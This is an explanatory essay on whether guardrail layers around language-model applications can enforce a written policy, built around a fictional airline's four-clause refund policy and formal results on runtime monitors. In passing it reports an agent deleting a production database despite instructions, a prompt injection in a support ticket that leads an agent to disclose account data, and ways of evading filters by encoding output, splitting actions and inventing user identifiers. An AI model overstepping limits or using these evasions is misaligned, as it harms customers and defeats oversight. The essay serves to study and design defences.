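# Whether External Guardrail Layers Can Make Language Model Applications Policy-Compliant

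## What guardrail layers are and what compliance means

A large language model only takes in text and produces more text. Companies build products from it by writing ordinary software that collects a customer's message, adds instructions and background documents, sends everything to the model and acts on the output. A guardrail layer is a part of that software that checks inputs, outputs or proposed actions against rules and can block, change or report them. Companies add guardrail layers for many reasons, such as filtering abuse or catching stray card numbers. In a more demanding use, an organization hopes these checks can make the application follow its written policy, meaning the organization's rules as its staff, lawyers or regulators wrote them in ordinary language.

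Guardrail layers differ from training a model to refuse certain requests, which changes the model itself. They also differ from writing the policy into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the application sends to the model before every conversation. In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026) calls the system-prompt approach "Pretty Please" enforcement, because the instruction is only a request, with no mechanism to make the model follow it. Her example is a coding agent (an agent is a system in which a language model chooses a series of actions) that deleted a production database after a clear instruction to change nothing.

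Sources use the word "guardrail" differently. In *guardscope* (2026), a tool for measuring which actions get checked, guardrails are software that screens inputs and outputs, one of several categories of runtime control. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) use the word for checks inside the agent's own code. They regard these checks as self-regulation and want an external engine that every action has to pass through. That engine is also a guardrail layer under the definition above.

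### An airline's policy and one request

Suppose an airline runs a customer-service assistant on a language model, under a policy with four clauses:

1. The airline gives no refund on a non-refundable ticket more than 24 hours after booking.
2. The assistant must obtain the customer's explicit confirmation before cancelling.
3. The assistant must not mislead customers about their rights.
4. The airline must treat comparable customers alike.

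The fictional airline resembles one in τ²-bench, a test environment in which agents serve simulated customers. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out that the τ²-bench airline's policy document states twice that the booking software does not check the cancellation rules, so either the model or an added check has to stop a cancellation that breaks them. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) list six functions that let the τ²-bench agent make changes: booking, cancelling, changing flights, changing passengers, changing bags, and sending a certificate.

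Suppose a customer of the fictional airline bought a non-refundable ticket three days ago and wants to cancel it for a refund because her plans have changed. Her request can go through four enforcement points, which are places in the application where a check runs.

An input check examines the first of these, her message, before the model receives anything. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists content safety, topic control, masking personal data and detecting jailbreaks (wording meant to get a model past its restrictions) as common uses. Her message passes all of these checks, as it should, because asking for a refund breaks no clause.

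Next the application searches the airline's documents and adds some passages about fares. A check on retrieved text can drop a passage that is outdated or comes from a source the airline does not trust. Planted instructions are a worse problem. Kaptein and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that reads a support ticket containing hidden commands, follows them, and discloses account data. Reading a ticket and answering a question are both allowed, so a check that looks at either step alone finds no violation.

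The model then drafts a reply. If it writes that she can claim a refund within thirty days, the draft breaks clause 3, and a check on the reply is the last chance to stop it before she reads it. A better draft would explain that this fare is non-refundable and ask whether she still wants to cancel.

She replies that she does, and the model produces a tool call, which is a request to run an outside function. The call contains the name of the cancellation function and her reservation number. The application's code executes the call, not the model, so a check that runs before execution can still enforce clauses 1 and 2 before the airline's records change. In Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, a handler that runs before a tool call can deny it, ask for confirmation or alter it. A handler that runs after the call, when the refund has already gone out, can only let the result proceed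 or transform it.

Some designs divide the process into more stages. Microsoft's published Agent Control Specification has eight interception points, including the start and end of a session and the full context sent to the model. An available interception point may still have no check attached. Microsoft's documentation for its Foundry service describes an agent with a violence filter only on user input and the final output. Nothing scans that agent's tool calls or their results, and the underlying model's guardrail does not apply because the agent's guardrail replaces it entirely.

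### Three kinds of check

Checks differ in how they reach a verdict. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, sorts them into rule-based, model-based and LLM-based checks, and the same categories suit business policy.

A deterministic rule is a check written as code or logic that always gives the same verdict on the same input. For clause 1, the rule might deny a refund if the fare is non-refundable and more than 24 hours have passed since booking. It needs only the fare type and booking time from the booking record and the current time, so pleading in the chat does not affect it. The rule can still be wrong. If the booking system stores local times and the rule treats them as universal time, it will consistently refuse some customers 20 hours after they book.

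A trained classifier is a model, often a small one, that has learned from labelled examples to recognise certain categories of content. It gives a score or a severity level, and a threshold turns that into a verdict. In Foundry, for instance, the "low" setting flags content of low severity and above, while "high" flags only high-severity content. Meta's Llama Guard is a well-known trained classifier. *AgentTrust* (2026) identifies its weakness with actions: its verdict on a command that erases an entire disk depends on the surrounding text, although the important fact is that nobody can undo the command.

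A model judge is a language model prompted with all or part of a policy to decide whether a text or action breaks it. In the design described in Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints*, the operator writes a prompt of up to 5,000 characters, the judge returns a flag and a confidence figure, and any positive flag blocks the message, however low the confidence. With a model judge, nobody has to translate clause 3 into code. But the verdict may vary from run to run, and its quality is limited by what the judge receives. The Databricks judge gets one message, without the earlier turns, the system prompt or the contents of tool calls. With the fare rules in its prompt, it could catch a false promise of a refund, but it could not establish whether the customer had confirmed a cancellation. Kang and colleagues' PolicyGuard instead gives the judge the policy and the whole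 conversation whenever the agent proposes to change a booking. The judge marks each requirement as met or not met, then passes or blocks the call.

Classifiers and judges overlap, since Llama Guard, a classifier, is itself a fine-tuned language model. In practice, a classifier's categories come mostly from its training, while anyone with access to a judge's prompt can quickly rewrite it.

Baracaldo calls deterministic mechanisms "hard" and those that rely on a model "soft". She advises using hard ones wherever the policy is concrete enough and accepting soft ones where the definition is fuzzy, as with hate speech or flattery. On that advice, clause 1 goes into code and clause 3 goes to a judge. Clause 2 is harder to place, because "did she confirm?" is a concrete question but the answer has to be found in a free-form conversation.

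Any of these checks can make two kinds of error. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of violations that a check lets through. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of compliant cases that it blocks. If 200 of 10,000 refund requests break clause 1, a check that passes 10 of those 200 has a miss rate of 5 percent. If it also blocks 98 of the 9,800 compliant requests, its false alarm rate is 1 percent. A stricter classifier threshold generally lowers the miss rate and raises the false alarm rate.

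### What happens when a check fires

The simplest response to a failed check is to block the message. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, when a message fails the input check, the model doesn't answer it and the customer receives a fixed text that the operator wrote in advance. A check can also rewrite a message, as the Databricks filter for personal data does when it replaces an email address with a placeholder before the model receives the text.

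Asking the model to try again is more useful when it is an agent. When PolicyGuard blocks an agent, it returns a short note naming the missing step, so the agent can go back and, for example, ask the customer to confirm. Kang and colleagues say a policy check needs this feedback, because a refusal alone leaves a customer with a legitimate request stuck.

Escalation hands the case to a person. Kaptein and colleagues value this but doubt that it scales. A fleet of agents can generate more approval requests than people can meaningfully review, and a reviewer with too much context to read under time pressure may approve requests without properly checking them.

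Finally, a check may only log. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a detect mode that reports what a guardrail would have caught but takes no action, so that operators can look for false positives and negatives before they turn on enforcement. The mode also determines what happens when the check itself fails. A Databricks guardrail in enforcing mode is fail-closed, meaning that it stops the request if the judge times out or returns something unreadable. In log mode, the same failure silently lets the request through.

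Commercial and open-source products package these parts in different ways. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's library, runs checks ("rails") on inputs, retrieved text, the flow of dialogue, tool calls and outputs. Guardrails AI supplies validators for a model's output. For each validator, the developer chooses whether a failure leads to a new attempt, a correction, an empty answer, an error or only a log entry, according to Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions*. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails offers six safeguards, including exact word matching, probabilistic detection of personal data and validation of replies against logical rules, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*.

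### Three meanings of "policy-compliant"

When a vendor or a compliance officer calls an application policy-compliant, the phrase can carry at least three different claims.

One claim is that no violating action can occur. For clause 1, this means that no sequence of messages can lead to a forbidden refund. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish voluntary compliance, where the agent is responsible for calling the checker and might not do so, from enforced compliance, where the architecture prevents the agent from bypassing the checker. Only enforced compliance could support this claim. Even then, they assume that the agent stays inside the environment the checker governs, but an agent that can write and run its own code might reach the booking database directly.

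The compliance claim also tends to be limited to what a checker can express. *LEANGUARD* (2026) encodes the policies of three businesses, including the τ²-bench airline, in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. It formalizes (turns into rules that a program can evaluate) only the part of each policy that a check on tool calls can enforce. After people reviewed and corrected the drafts, this produced 45 rules over 43 tools. *LEANGUARD* also scores compliance separately from task completion, which is sensible because an assistant that refuses every request never breaks clause 1.

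Another claim is that violations stay below a stated rate. Here Kaptein and colleagues give the most explicit version. For each policy *j*, a function returns a probability π_j that the proposed action breaks it, given the agent's identity, the steps it has taken so far and facts that the organization holds about its other agents. The score for the step is the chance that the action breaks at least one policy:

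v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…

With two policies at 0.02 and 0.05, v is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.07. The organization then tries to do as much useful work as possible while keeping the expected total of these scores, taken at the end of each task, under a risk budget B. A budget of 0.1 means that it tolerates an expected 0.1 policy-violating tasks completing at any moment. The multiplication is exact only if the risks of breaking each policy are independent. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so it leaves open where trustworthy values of π would come from. The approach does make the tradeoff between work and risk explicit, since a manager who would accept one wrongful refund in ten thousand under clause 1 would have to write that number down.

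The remaining claim is that the organization can show that its controls were adequate. This requires evidence of which checks ran, which version of the policy they used, how the organization tested them, and what they blocked. Baracaldo says that compliance requires logging. Kaptein and colleagues also require policy functions to be deterministic, so that an auditor who has the stored inputs can reproduce each score. Commercial records are less complete. Databricks writes each judge's verdict to a table that an auditor can join to the original request, but requests that an input check blocks don't appear in the main traffic table, so the auditor has to look for them in the usage log. AWS recommends that customers keep testing its filters. It updates the underlying models automatically, so an airline's test results from March may describe a filter that no longer runs in September.

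An application can comply in one of these senses and not in another. An airline that wrongly refunds one ticket in a million fails the first but passes the second at any error rate a manager is likely to allow, and whether it passes the third depends on its paperwork. Another airline might never break a clause and still have no evidence to show a regulator. Each sense therefore calls for different evidence. A proof about a checker supports the first, for the clauses that the checker covers, and measured miss rates support the second. The third depends on records of testing and operation, and on how outsiders read them.

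### The case for a separate layer, and the doubt about it

The case for guardrail layers rests largely on their separation from the model. The airline can replace its model without changing the rule for clause 1. *NeMo Guardrails* (2023), the paper that introduced NVIDIA's toolkit, describes its programmable rails as model-agnostic and as a supplement to the behaviour trained into the model. AWS lets an application call its guardrails without invoking a foundation model. Separate rules are also easy to update. Baracaldo borrows an arrangement from older access-control systems, in which one component intercepts the action, another decides whether to allow it, and a third stores the rules. If the refund window moves from 24 to 48 hours, someone can edit the stored rule without retraining the model. The layer also leaves a record. When a validator fails, Guardrails AI logs the failure before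 taking any corrective action.

Microsoft observes in introducing its specification that an instruction in a prompt sits in the same stream as user input, retrieved documents and possibly an attacker's text. A rule in code stays outside that stream. The case for rules in code also holds without attackers. Kang and colleagues stress that with company policies the customer and the agent are typically both honest and the failures are procedural, such as a refund issued before anyone has verified the customer's identity. A checklist outside the model should be good at catching such skipped steps.

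The main doubt is that a check evaluates a predicate, a yes-or-no test on the information the program has, rather than the policy itself. The predicate is a proxy for what the policy's writers meant. The proxy is close for clause 1, but problems already appear with clause 2. A developer could add a field called "customer confirmed" to the cancellation function and write a rule that requires it to be true, but the model fills in that field, so the rule verifies only that the model wrote "true".

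Kang and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of the requirements in the τ²-bench airline policy are procedural in this way (consent, prior look-ups, summaries, the order of steps) and that a check which receives only the tool call cannot verify them. They also report that the published airline policy for PCAS, a rival system with formal guarantees, tests for such requirements by searching messages for listed keywords. This search could miss consent phrased as "fine, do it" and accept "yes, but only the return flight" as full consent. Kang and colleagues are describing competitors of their own system, so their account may be biased, but the basic limit follows from what the checks receive.

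They also tested the point on their own judge by removing the dialogue from its input but keeping the policy. In 104 runs on tasks that called for a legitimate booking change, with GPT 5.4 as both agent and judge, no change went through. That judge erred towards refusal. One with a laxer prompt would presumably have allowed violations, and without the dialogue neither could have told a confirmed cancellation from an unconfirmed one.

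The proxy fits clause 3 even less well. A filter can compare each sentence of a reply with the airline's documents and find them all accurate, while the reply misleads by leaving out the exception that applies to this customer. Compliance with clause 4 depends on how conversations compare with one another, so a check that looks at one request at a time cannot test it. A shared store of past decisions, like the one in Kaptein and colleagues' framework, could make the comparison possible, but somebody at the airline would first have to write down which customers count as comparable.

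## What a runtime check can guarantee in theory

Some gaps between a written policy and its checks come from careless rules, and an engineer can close them by writing better rules. Others would remain even with perfect rules, because they result from when a check runs and what information it gets. The basic result on these gaps predates language models and concerns programs that guard files and networks.

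### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied the class of mechanisms that observe a system step by step and stop it when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and operating system file access controls work this way. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026), a paper on authorizing agents' actions, puts agent guardrails in the same class. In the airline's case, the steps are messages and tool calls, and a run is the whole sequence of them in one customer's conversation.

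A monitor of this kind has the steps so far and nothing else. It has no information about what the system would do next, or what it would have done for somebody else. From this Schneider derived three requirements that a rule must meet before any such monitor can enforce it:

1. The rule judges each run by itself, without reference to other runs.
2. If a partial run breaks the rule, every continuation of it breaks the rule too. The run might end at any moment, so the monitor cannot wait for a later step to put things right.
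3. A run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps, which gives the monitor a definite point at which to stop it.

Rules that meet all three are called "safety properties", meaning rules of the form "this bad thing never happens". The bad thing need not be dangerous, and the rule may depend on everything that happened earlier in the run. Basin et al. (2012), who refined Schneider's analysis, give access rules based on past behaviour as an example. Schneider's monitor ends the run, whereas a guardrail usually refuses one call and lets the conversation continue. Schneider argued that letting the monitor do this as well would not change which rules it can enforce.

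Clause 1 qualifies because a run breaks it at the moment of the forbidden refund, and the monitor can refuse that call. Rules that require an action are much harder to enforce. If the airline also promised to pay every eligible refund within seven days, the monitor could not stop time, so the deadline could pass without any call for it to block. Schneider makes this point about a rule that nobody may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource. In his commercial example, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except deliver, but it cannot make the seller deliver. Guardrail layers are therefore better suited to enforcing a policy's prohibitions than its duties.

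Clause 2 needs a monitor with memory. Schneider describes such monitors as small state machines, and this clause needs only two states. In the "not confirmed" state, the machine has no transition for a cancellation call, so the monitor blocks it. A confirmation switches the machine to "confirmed", and a cancellation switches it back, so one "yes" does not cover two bookings. *VIGIL* (2026), a system that enforces the instructions written for an agent's skills, handles ordering requirements similarly, allowing an action to run only if a particular guard step came before it.

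Clause 3 qualifies if the airline treats a misleading message as a violation as soon as the assistant sends it. It does not qualify if the airline considers only the customer's understanding at the end of the conversation, because a later message could correct the false impression. The airline can choose the stricter reading, since a monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the looser one, but the monitor will then stop some conversations that would have turned out fine. A bigger obstacle is that Schneider's machines need a test that a program can compute at each step, and nobody has such a test for "misleading".

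Clause 4 fails the first requirement. Suppose two comparable customers, Ana and Ben, each ask the airline to waive a change fee. The airline complies if the assistant waives the fee for both or refuses both, so a monitor that judges one run at a time has to pass runs that end in a waiver and runs that end in a refusal. It will then also pass a waiver for Ana and a refusal for Ben, which clause 4 forbids, because neither run violates the clause on its own. Computer scientists call rules of this kind hyperproperties, and *Local Allow, Global Deny* concludes that agent guardrails cannot enforce them for the same reason.

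The airline could try to get around this by treating its whole service as one long run, with a shared store of past decisions. The violation would then occur at a definite step, when Ben is refused after Ana's waiver, but blocking the refusal would not give Ben a waiver. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) extends this theory to agents with tools and cites later work on monitors that can suppress actions and reinsert them, which enforce more rules than Schneider's. A monitor that issued Ben's waiver on its own would be making the airline's business decisions. Even then, it could not establish whether Ben would have received the waiver under a different name, because that conversation never took place.

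The remaining option is to enforce a stricter rule. The airline could forbid discretionary waivers altogether, so that the assistant could not grant them unequally. Schneider observes that monitors said to prevent information leaks similarly enforce a stricter rule that implies the wanted one.

### What a check loses when it receives only the call

The two-state monitor for clause 2 works only if it receives confirmations as recognizable events, but many guardrail checks receive only the proposed tool call. Kang and colleagues prove what such a check loses in an appendix to the PolicyGuard paper.

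Take a cancellation call that complies with the policy after some conversations and breaks it after others. A check limited to the call has the same input both times, so it has to treat the two cases alike, and in one of them it will be wrong. The size of the error follows from a short calculation. Let *q* be the share of cases in which the call is compliant. A check that always passes the call is wrong in the remaining 1 − *q*, and one that always blocks it is wrong in *q*. A check could also pass the call at random with probability *r*, and its error would then be

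*r*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *r*)*q*

This is linear in *r*, so it is lowest at one end of *r*'s range, and the minimum error is the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*.

Suppose the assistant proposes 1,000 cancellations and customers have confirmed 700 of them. The calls differ only in their reservation numbers, which carry no information about consent, so a check that sees only the call cannot tell which ones were confirmed. Allowing every call produces 300 cancellations without consent, while blocking every call stops 700 that customers wanted. No check limited to the call can make fewer than 300 mistakes on average, an error rate of 30 percent, whether it is a line of code or the strongest model on the market. A check that also received the conversation could in principle make none.

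Counting all mistakes equally favours passing every call here, which an airline may not want. Other settings don't help, because a check that passes a share *r* of these calls without regard to consent has a miss rate of *r* and a false alarm rate of 1 − *r*. The two rates always add up to 1, which is no better than random guessing.

Kang and colleagues state their theorem for checks that give a probability of compliance, scored by the squared gap between that probability and the truth (the Brier score, where lower is better). If *A* is the call and *p* is the probability of compliance given the call and its full history, the best score that a call-only check can reach is

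E[*p*(1 − *p*)] + E[Var(*p* | *A*)]

Here E means the average over cases. E[*p*(1 − *p*)] is the uncertainty that remains even with the full history, for instance because a customer's answer was ambiguous. E[Var(*p* | *A*)] is the error added by omitting the history, which depends on how much *p* varies among conversations that end in the same call. The proof splits the squared error into these two parts and notes that the best guess for a given call is the average of *p* over its possible histories. In the example, each customer either confirmed or did not, so *p* is 1 or 0 and the first part is zero. The best call-only check always outputs 0.7, and its score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, all of it due to the missing conversation.

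When Kang and colleagues' judge could not see the dialogue, it blocked every change, including the legitimate ones. A better model with the same information would still have had to choose between blocking legitimate changes and allowing prohibited ones.

Since the limit concerns information, a designer can avoid it by changing what the check receives. Giving the conversation to a model judge removes the lower bound on the error, but the judge can still misread the conversation. The application can also produce evidence that a program can read, such as a record that the customer pressed a "confirm" button for this cancellation.

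### LEANGUARD's admission rule

*LEANGUARD* works from recorded evidence. When the agent proposes a tool call, a piece of ordinary software called an adapter collects the relevant facts from the booking database and from the log of earlier steps. The policy then decides:

allow ⇔ (some permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no evaluation error)

A permit authorizes a class of calls, and any call without a permit is denied by default. A requirement is a further condition that must hold whenever it applies, such as a recorded confirmation before a cancellation, so even a broad permit cannot override an unmet requirement. A prohibition blocks a call no matter which other rules it satisfies. The Lean version of the τ²-bench airline policy has 14 rules, including a single permit for the airline's tools, and expresses every ban as a requirement.

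The condition on errors matters because missing data can otherwise cause a check to allow a forbidden action. Suppose a rule allows a refund unless the fare is non-refundable, and the fare field is empty for one booking. Carelessly written code evaluates "is the fare non-refundable?" as false and allows the refund. *LEANGUARD* distinguishes "false" from "could not evaluate" and denies the call if any relevant part fails to evaluate.

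Rules can also refer to the past through three operators, which test whether something held at the previous relevant event, happened at least once before, or has held ever since an earlier event. The airline could use the third to require that the customer confirmed and has not withdrawn that confirmation.

The soundness theorem guarantees that, for every policy and context, if *LEANGUARD* returns "allow", the context satisfies the policy's formal meaning. That meaning is defined in temporal logic, a logic for statements about sequences of events, separately from the code that evaluates rules at run time. The proof shows that the code and the definition agree on every possible history. Lean checks the proof once, when the operator builds the policy, so calls don't have to wait for it.

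Testing could not establish this, because the theorem also covers untested conversations. It holds even for policies that nobody would want, such as one without permits, which denies every call.

### Three conditions between the theorem and the policy

The theorem is about the evaluator. To extend it to the airline's records, *LEANGUARD* has to assume that the facts it receives are accurate and that every consequential tool call passes through it. Extending the theorem to the written policy also requires assuming that the reviewed rules express what the policy means.

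The proof does not cover the adapter, so if the adapter reads the wrong database column, a proved evaluator will consistently return wrong verdicts. *Agenra* (2026), which presents another authorization system with a verified Lean core, describes a monitor that follows its lookup rule correctly but gets the wrong address from a compromised directory. The agent can also supply false input. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that some failures on the τ-bench customer-service tests occur because the model invents user identifiers and so gets past the authentication check. A rule is vulnerable to this if it takes the customer's identity from the tool call instead of the login.

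The facts used in a check can also change before the action runs. *LEANGUARD* ties each snapshot of the database to a revision marker and logs an approved call before running it. If the booking system times out during a one-time refund, the agent cannot repeat the refund while its outcome is unknown.

Consent is the hardest fact to obtain. For an action that needs it, *LEANGUARD* builds a proposal containing the exact action, its arguments and the details shown to the customer. A confirmation is valid only for that proposal and can be used only once. The proof shows that a matching, unused confirmation exists, but it doesn't cover the step that turns the customer's own words into a confirmation. In the paper's experiments, a separate model call stood in for a confirmation screen, and some of its records were wrong, such as an approval that omitted the customer's payment limit. The observability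 problem of clause 2 has therefore moved from the check to whatever writes the consent record. It would be better to record consent through a real confirmation screen with a button.

In security engineering, complete mediation means that every consequential call passes through the monitor. The assumptions behind Schneider's result include complete mediation and isolation, which means that the monitored system cannot alter the monitor's memory or rules. Engineers can wrongly believe they have achieved complete mediation. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an operating system for agents with checks in its kernel, the innermost layer. Its author first claimed that all 123 paths from agent to system went through a check, but withdrew the claim after a rebuilt test tool that lists each path found 59 paths, of which 43 were checked. Mediation was complete for tool calls and for the functions that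 the system offers directly to agents, but six known gaps remained in the lower-level system-call interface.

Isolation has similar weak points. *Agenra* protects its monitor using object identity within a Python process, and the paper acknowledges that this does not isolate arbitrary Python code. If the airline lets its assistant run scripts in that process, the guarantee no longer holds. *LEANGUARD* refuses general shell commands because it cannot determine what they would do.

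A tool-call monitor does not check replies to the customer. If the assistant writes that a refund is on its way, no *LEANGUARD* rule applies, although the customer may rely on the promise.

The condition on meaning is the one that no proof about the evaluator can establish. If the people reviewing *LEANGUARD*'s rules overlooked an error in them, every proof would still hold. Schneider raised the same difficulty with a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The rule works only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". If the airline's rule for clause 1 covers only refunds, the assistant could send our customer a certificate worth her whole fare, and the theorem would still hold. The airline would have to decide whether that breaks clause 1.

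Schneider advises analysing the formal rules and comparing their consequences with what people intended. *Tether* (2026), a policy engine for agents, does this with proofs. Its user states a property that should always hold, for example that no sequence of permitted calls pays out on an expired non-refundable ticket. A language model then tries to prove it by induction, which means showing that the property holds at the start and that no permitted call can break it. Lean checks the proof, so a mistake by the model cannot produce a false guarantee. If the property looks false, the model proposes a sequence of calls that violates it. Such violations would be hard to find by reading *Tether*'s own test policy, which has 24 rules and many exemptions. The method only covers properties that somebody thinks to state, and *Agenra* notes that a monitor cannot enforce a requirement that is missing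 from its policy.

### Filtering text by its meaning

The theory is discouraging for clause 3, which concerns free text. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, distinguish syntactic constraints, such as a list of banned words, from semantic ones, such as a ban on instructions for a crime. They argue that no filter can reliably enforce semantic constraints. One reason is Rice's theorem, by which no general procedure can decide from a program's text how the program will behave. Another is that a user can have the model encode its answer so that only the user can decode it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, show under cryptographic assumptions that some models have harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from harmless ones. They prove a related result for outputs.

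These are worst-case results. Glukhov and colleagues accept that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to bounded texts and finite computers, and their encoding argument needs a model that reliably carries out the user's transformation. Ball and colleagues concede that the models they construct may behave in contrived ways, but add that flaws that first looked artificial have later led to real attacks on other systems. Neither paper rules out a filter that catches nearly all the misleading replies an honest customer would receive.

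Ball and colleagues' conclusion that filters outside the model cannot achieve safety is too broad for structured tool calls. The booking software cancels a reservation only when a call names the cancellation function and supplies a valid reservation number. An encoded cancellation would fail, so the check reads the same fields that the software acts on. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to determine, as it is when the check only has to compare 72 hours with 24. Free text inside a call is harder to check. A check can verify the recipient of an email with certainty, but the body raises all the problems of clause 3.

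One argument from Glukhov and colleagues does carry over to tool calls. They show that a user can collect harmless outputs in separate conversations and combine them into something forbidden. Similarly, six $100 refunds can get past a $500 cap unless the monitor keeps a running total for each customer across conversations.

Glukhov and colleagues also identify an exception, which is to restrict the model to replies approved in advance. Doing this for a whole assistant removes most of the reason to use a language model, but an airline could do it for one topic and answer every question about refund rights with a text from its lawyers.

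### Which guarantees are available

Only the checker itself comes with an unconditional guarantee. A verified evaluator returns the verdict its formula defines on every input. Schneider showed that monitors running side by side enforce the combination of their rules, so adding a check for clause 2 does not weaken the one for clause 1. Any guarantee about the application is conditional. Even an assistant that refuses every request complies with clause 1 only if nothing can bypass the refusal.

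A runtime check can give a strong conditional guarantee for Clause 1, because the relevant facts are in a database and violations are tool calls. It can do the same for Clause 2 if the application records consent in a form the check can verify. Both guarantees apply to single actions, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* distinguishes the safety of an action from the safety of a whole task. For example, if the assistant tries to move a passenger by cancelling her old flight and booking a new one, and the booking fails, she has no seat even though both calls were permitted. *Agenra* does not roll anything back when an approved call fails.

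No runtime monitor of Schneider's kind can guarantee clause 4 as the airline wrote it, or that the airline pays what it owes on time. A check that receives only the tool call can guarantee clause 2 only by blocking every cancellation. Clause 3 can be guaranteed only where the assistant uses approved wording. Elsewhere, a judge may still stop most misleading replies, but that supports only a claim about how often the judge works.

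## How much of a written policy can become checks

The guarantees described so far cover only the rules that somebody has written into a checker. An organization with a written policy also needs to know how many of its clauses can become rules and how closely those rules match the clauses' meaning. Both depend on the information needed to apply each clause.

### What a check needs for each clause

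The table sorts policy requirements by the information a check needs to evaluate them. The examples come from the τ²-bench airline policy, and the last column shows where the fictional airline's four clauses fall.

| What the check needs | Example from τ²-bench | Fictional airline |
|---|---|---|
| Values in the tool call | At most five passengers per reservation | None |
| Current records | No flight changes on a basic-economy reservation | Clause 1 (refund window) |
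| Order of events | A certificate for a delay only after the agent changes or cancels the booking | Part of clause 2 (confirmation) |
| What people said | The agent asks whether the customer wants insurance | Part of clause 2 |
| A judgement under an open standard | No subjective recommendations | Clause 3 (misleading) |
| Other customers' cases | None | Clause 4 (equal treatment) |

Clause 1 depends on the booking record, not on the call itself. Clause 2 belongs in two rows, because checking that a recorded confirmation came first is much easier than finding a confirmation in a conversation.

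Under clause 3, two lawyers with the whole conversation, the fare rules and the booking record could still disagree about whether a reply misled the customer by leaving something out. Before anyone can automate that clause, the airline has to decide what it counts as misleading, and any list it writes will miss some replies that are misleading.

An organization can sometimes move a clause up the table by changing the application, as a confirmation button does for clause 2. A fixed schedule of waivers would do something similar for clause 4, since the check would only have to compare each waiver with the schedule.

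### Where the two-thirds figure comes from

The claim that about two thirds of the τ²-bench airline policy is procedural comes from a hand count by Kang and colleagues. They split the 167-line policy into 43 single requirements, following its section headings. They left out sentences that only inform, such as how many days a refund takes, and the two notes about what the booking software does not check.

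A requirement counted as "argument-level" if a program could verify it from the tool call's arguments plus some calculation, and as "process-level" if verification needed the dialogue or the result of an earlier look-up. Of the 43 requirements, 14 were argument-level and 29 (67.4 percent) were process-level. Three cases were borderline, and moving all three to the argument level lowers the process-level share to 60.5 percent. In the booking section, seven of the 13 requirements were argument-level, while none of the five in the cancellation section were.

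The process-level group includes requirements that need a database look-up and requirements that need the dialogue, which a designer would treat differently. According to the labels in the paper, ten of the 29 requirements need only a look-up, such as whether a reservation is basic economy, and a check with its own access to the booking database can do this itself. Another 15 need only the dialogue, and four need both. A check that receives the call and can read the database could therefore verify 24 of the 43 requirements, or 56 percent, and the remaining 19 depend on the conversation.

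Even among those 19, some need no understanding of language. Three require the agent to get the user ID from the customer, which a login would make unnecessary. One limits the agent to a single tool call per turn, and a program can count calls. However, a few argument-level labels look generous. The ban on changing a trip's origin or destination has that label, although a check would need the original booking to enforce it.

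Kang and colleagues did the labelling themselves, and a large procedural share favours their system, which reads the dialogue. But they print every label with its line number in the policy, so readers can redo the count. The majority would hold under most recounts if the check receives only the call, but not if the check also has a database connection.

The count also gives every requirement equal weight, so the rule that each extra bag costs $50 counts as much as the rule on who may cancel, which combines four alternative conditions.

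### One clause as a predicate

Turning a clause into a predicate can go wrong in three ways, even for clause 1. A developer might write:

deny the refund ⇔ (fare = non-refundable) ∧ (now − booking time > 24 hours)

This correctly denies a refund to the customer who bought her ticket three days ago.

Suppose the developer attaches this predicate only to the cancellation function. In τ²-bench, the airline also refunds the difference when a passenger moves to a cheaper cabin, and the agent makes that change with a different function. If the fictional airline works the same way, the assistant could move a business-class customer to economy on the third day and refund much of her fare without running the predicate. This omission lowers coverage, the share of a policy's requirements that some check represents.

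Next, suppose the predicate runs on every function that pays money back, but takes the booking time from a field that changes whenever someone edits the reservation. The developer has read "after booking" as "after the latest version of the booking", so a customer can reopen her refund window by changing her seat. Coverage is complete because every part of the clause has a check. The failure is in fidelity, which is how accurately a check expresses its requirement.

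The remaining failure occurs at run time, even though the rule is correct. The airline also wants to stop the assistant from promising refunds that clause 1 forbids, so it checks replies against the same rule. Software can match "you are eligible for a refund" to the rule's conclusion, but it may find no statement about refunds in "don't worry, you won't lose any money on this", which leaves the rule with nothing to evaluate. Reviewing the rule would not reveal this problem, because the failure is in recognising the facts.

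### Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, one of the safeguards in Bedrock Guardrails, are built for replies of this kind. The fullest account of how they work is *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS.

Software first splits the policy document into passages, and a language model picks out the statements that logic can express. For each statement, the model writes typed variables with plain-language descriptions, and rules that connect them. If a rule contains a syntax error, the software sends it back to the model for repair. Clause 1 might produce variables for fare type, hours since booking, and refund eligibility, along with a rule that a non-refundable fare is not eligible for a refund more than 24 hours after booking.

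The software then combines the passages by comparing the variables' descriptions numerically and merging variables that appear to mean the same thing. Policies often state a rule in one section and its exception in another. If the two sections use separate variables for eligibility, the exception never affects the rule.

People can then review the result. A linter, a program that looks for suspicious patterns, flags unused variables and contradictory rules. Experts can read the rules in logical notation or as template-generated English sentences, and write corrections in ordinary language for a model to apply. The AWS product also generates a fidelity report that scores coverage and accuracy and links each rule to the sentences it came from. Reading every rule carefully gives the strongest assurance, but one 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables.

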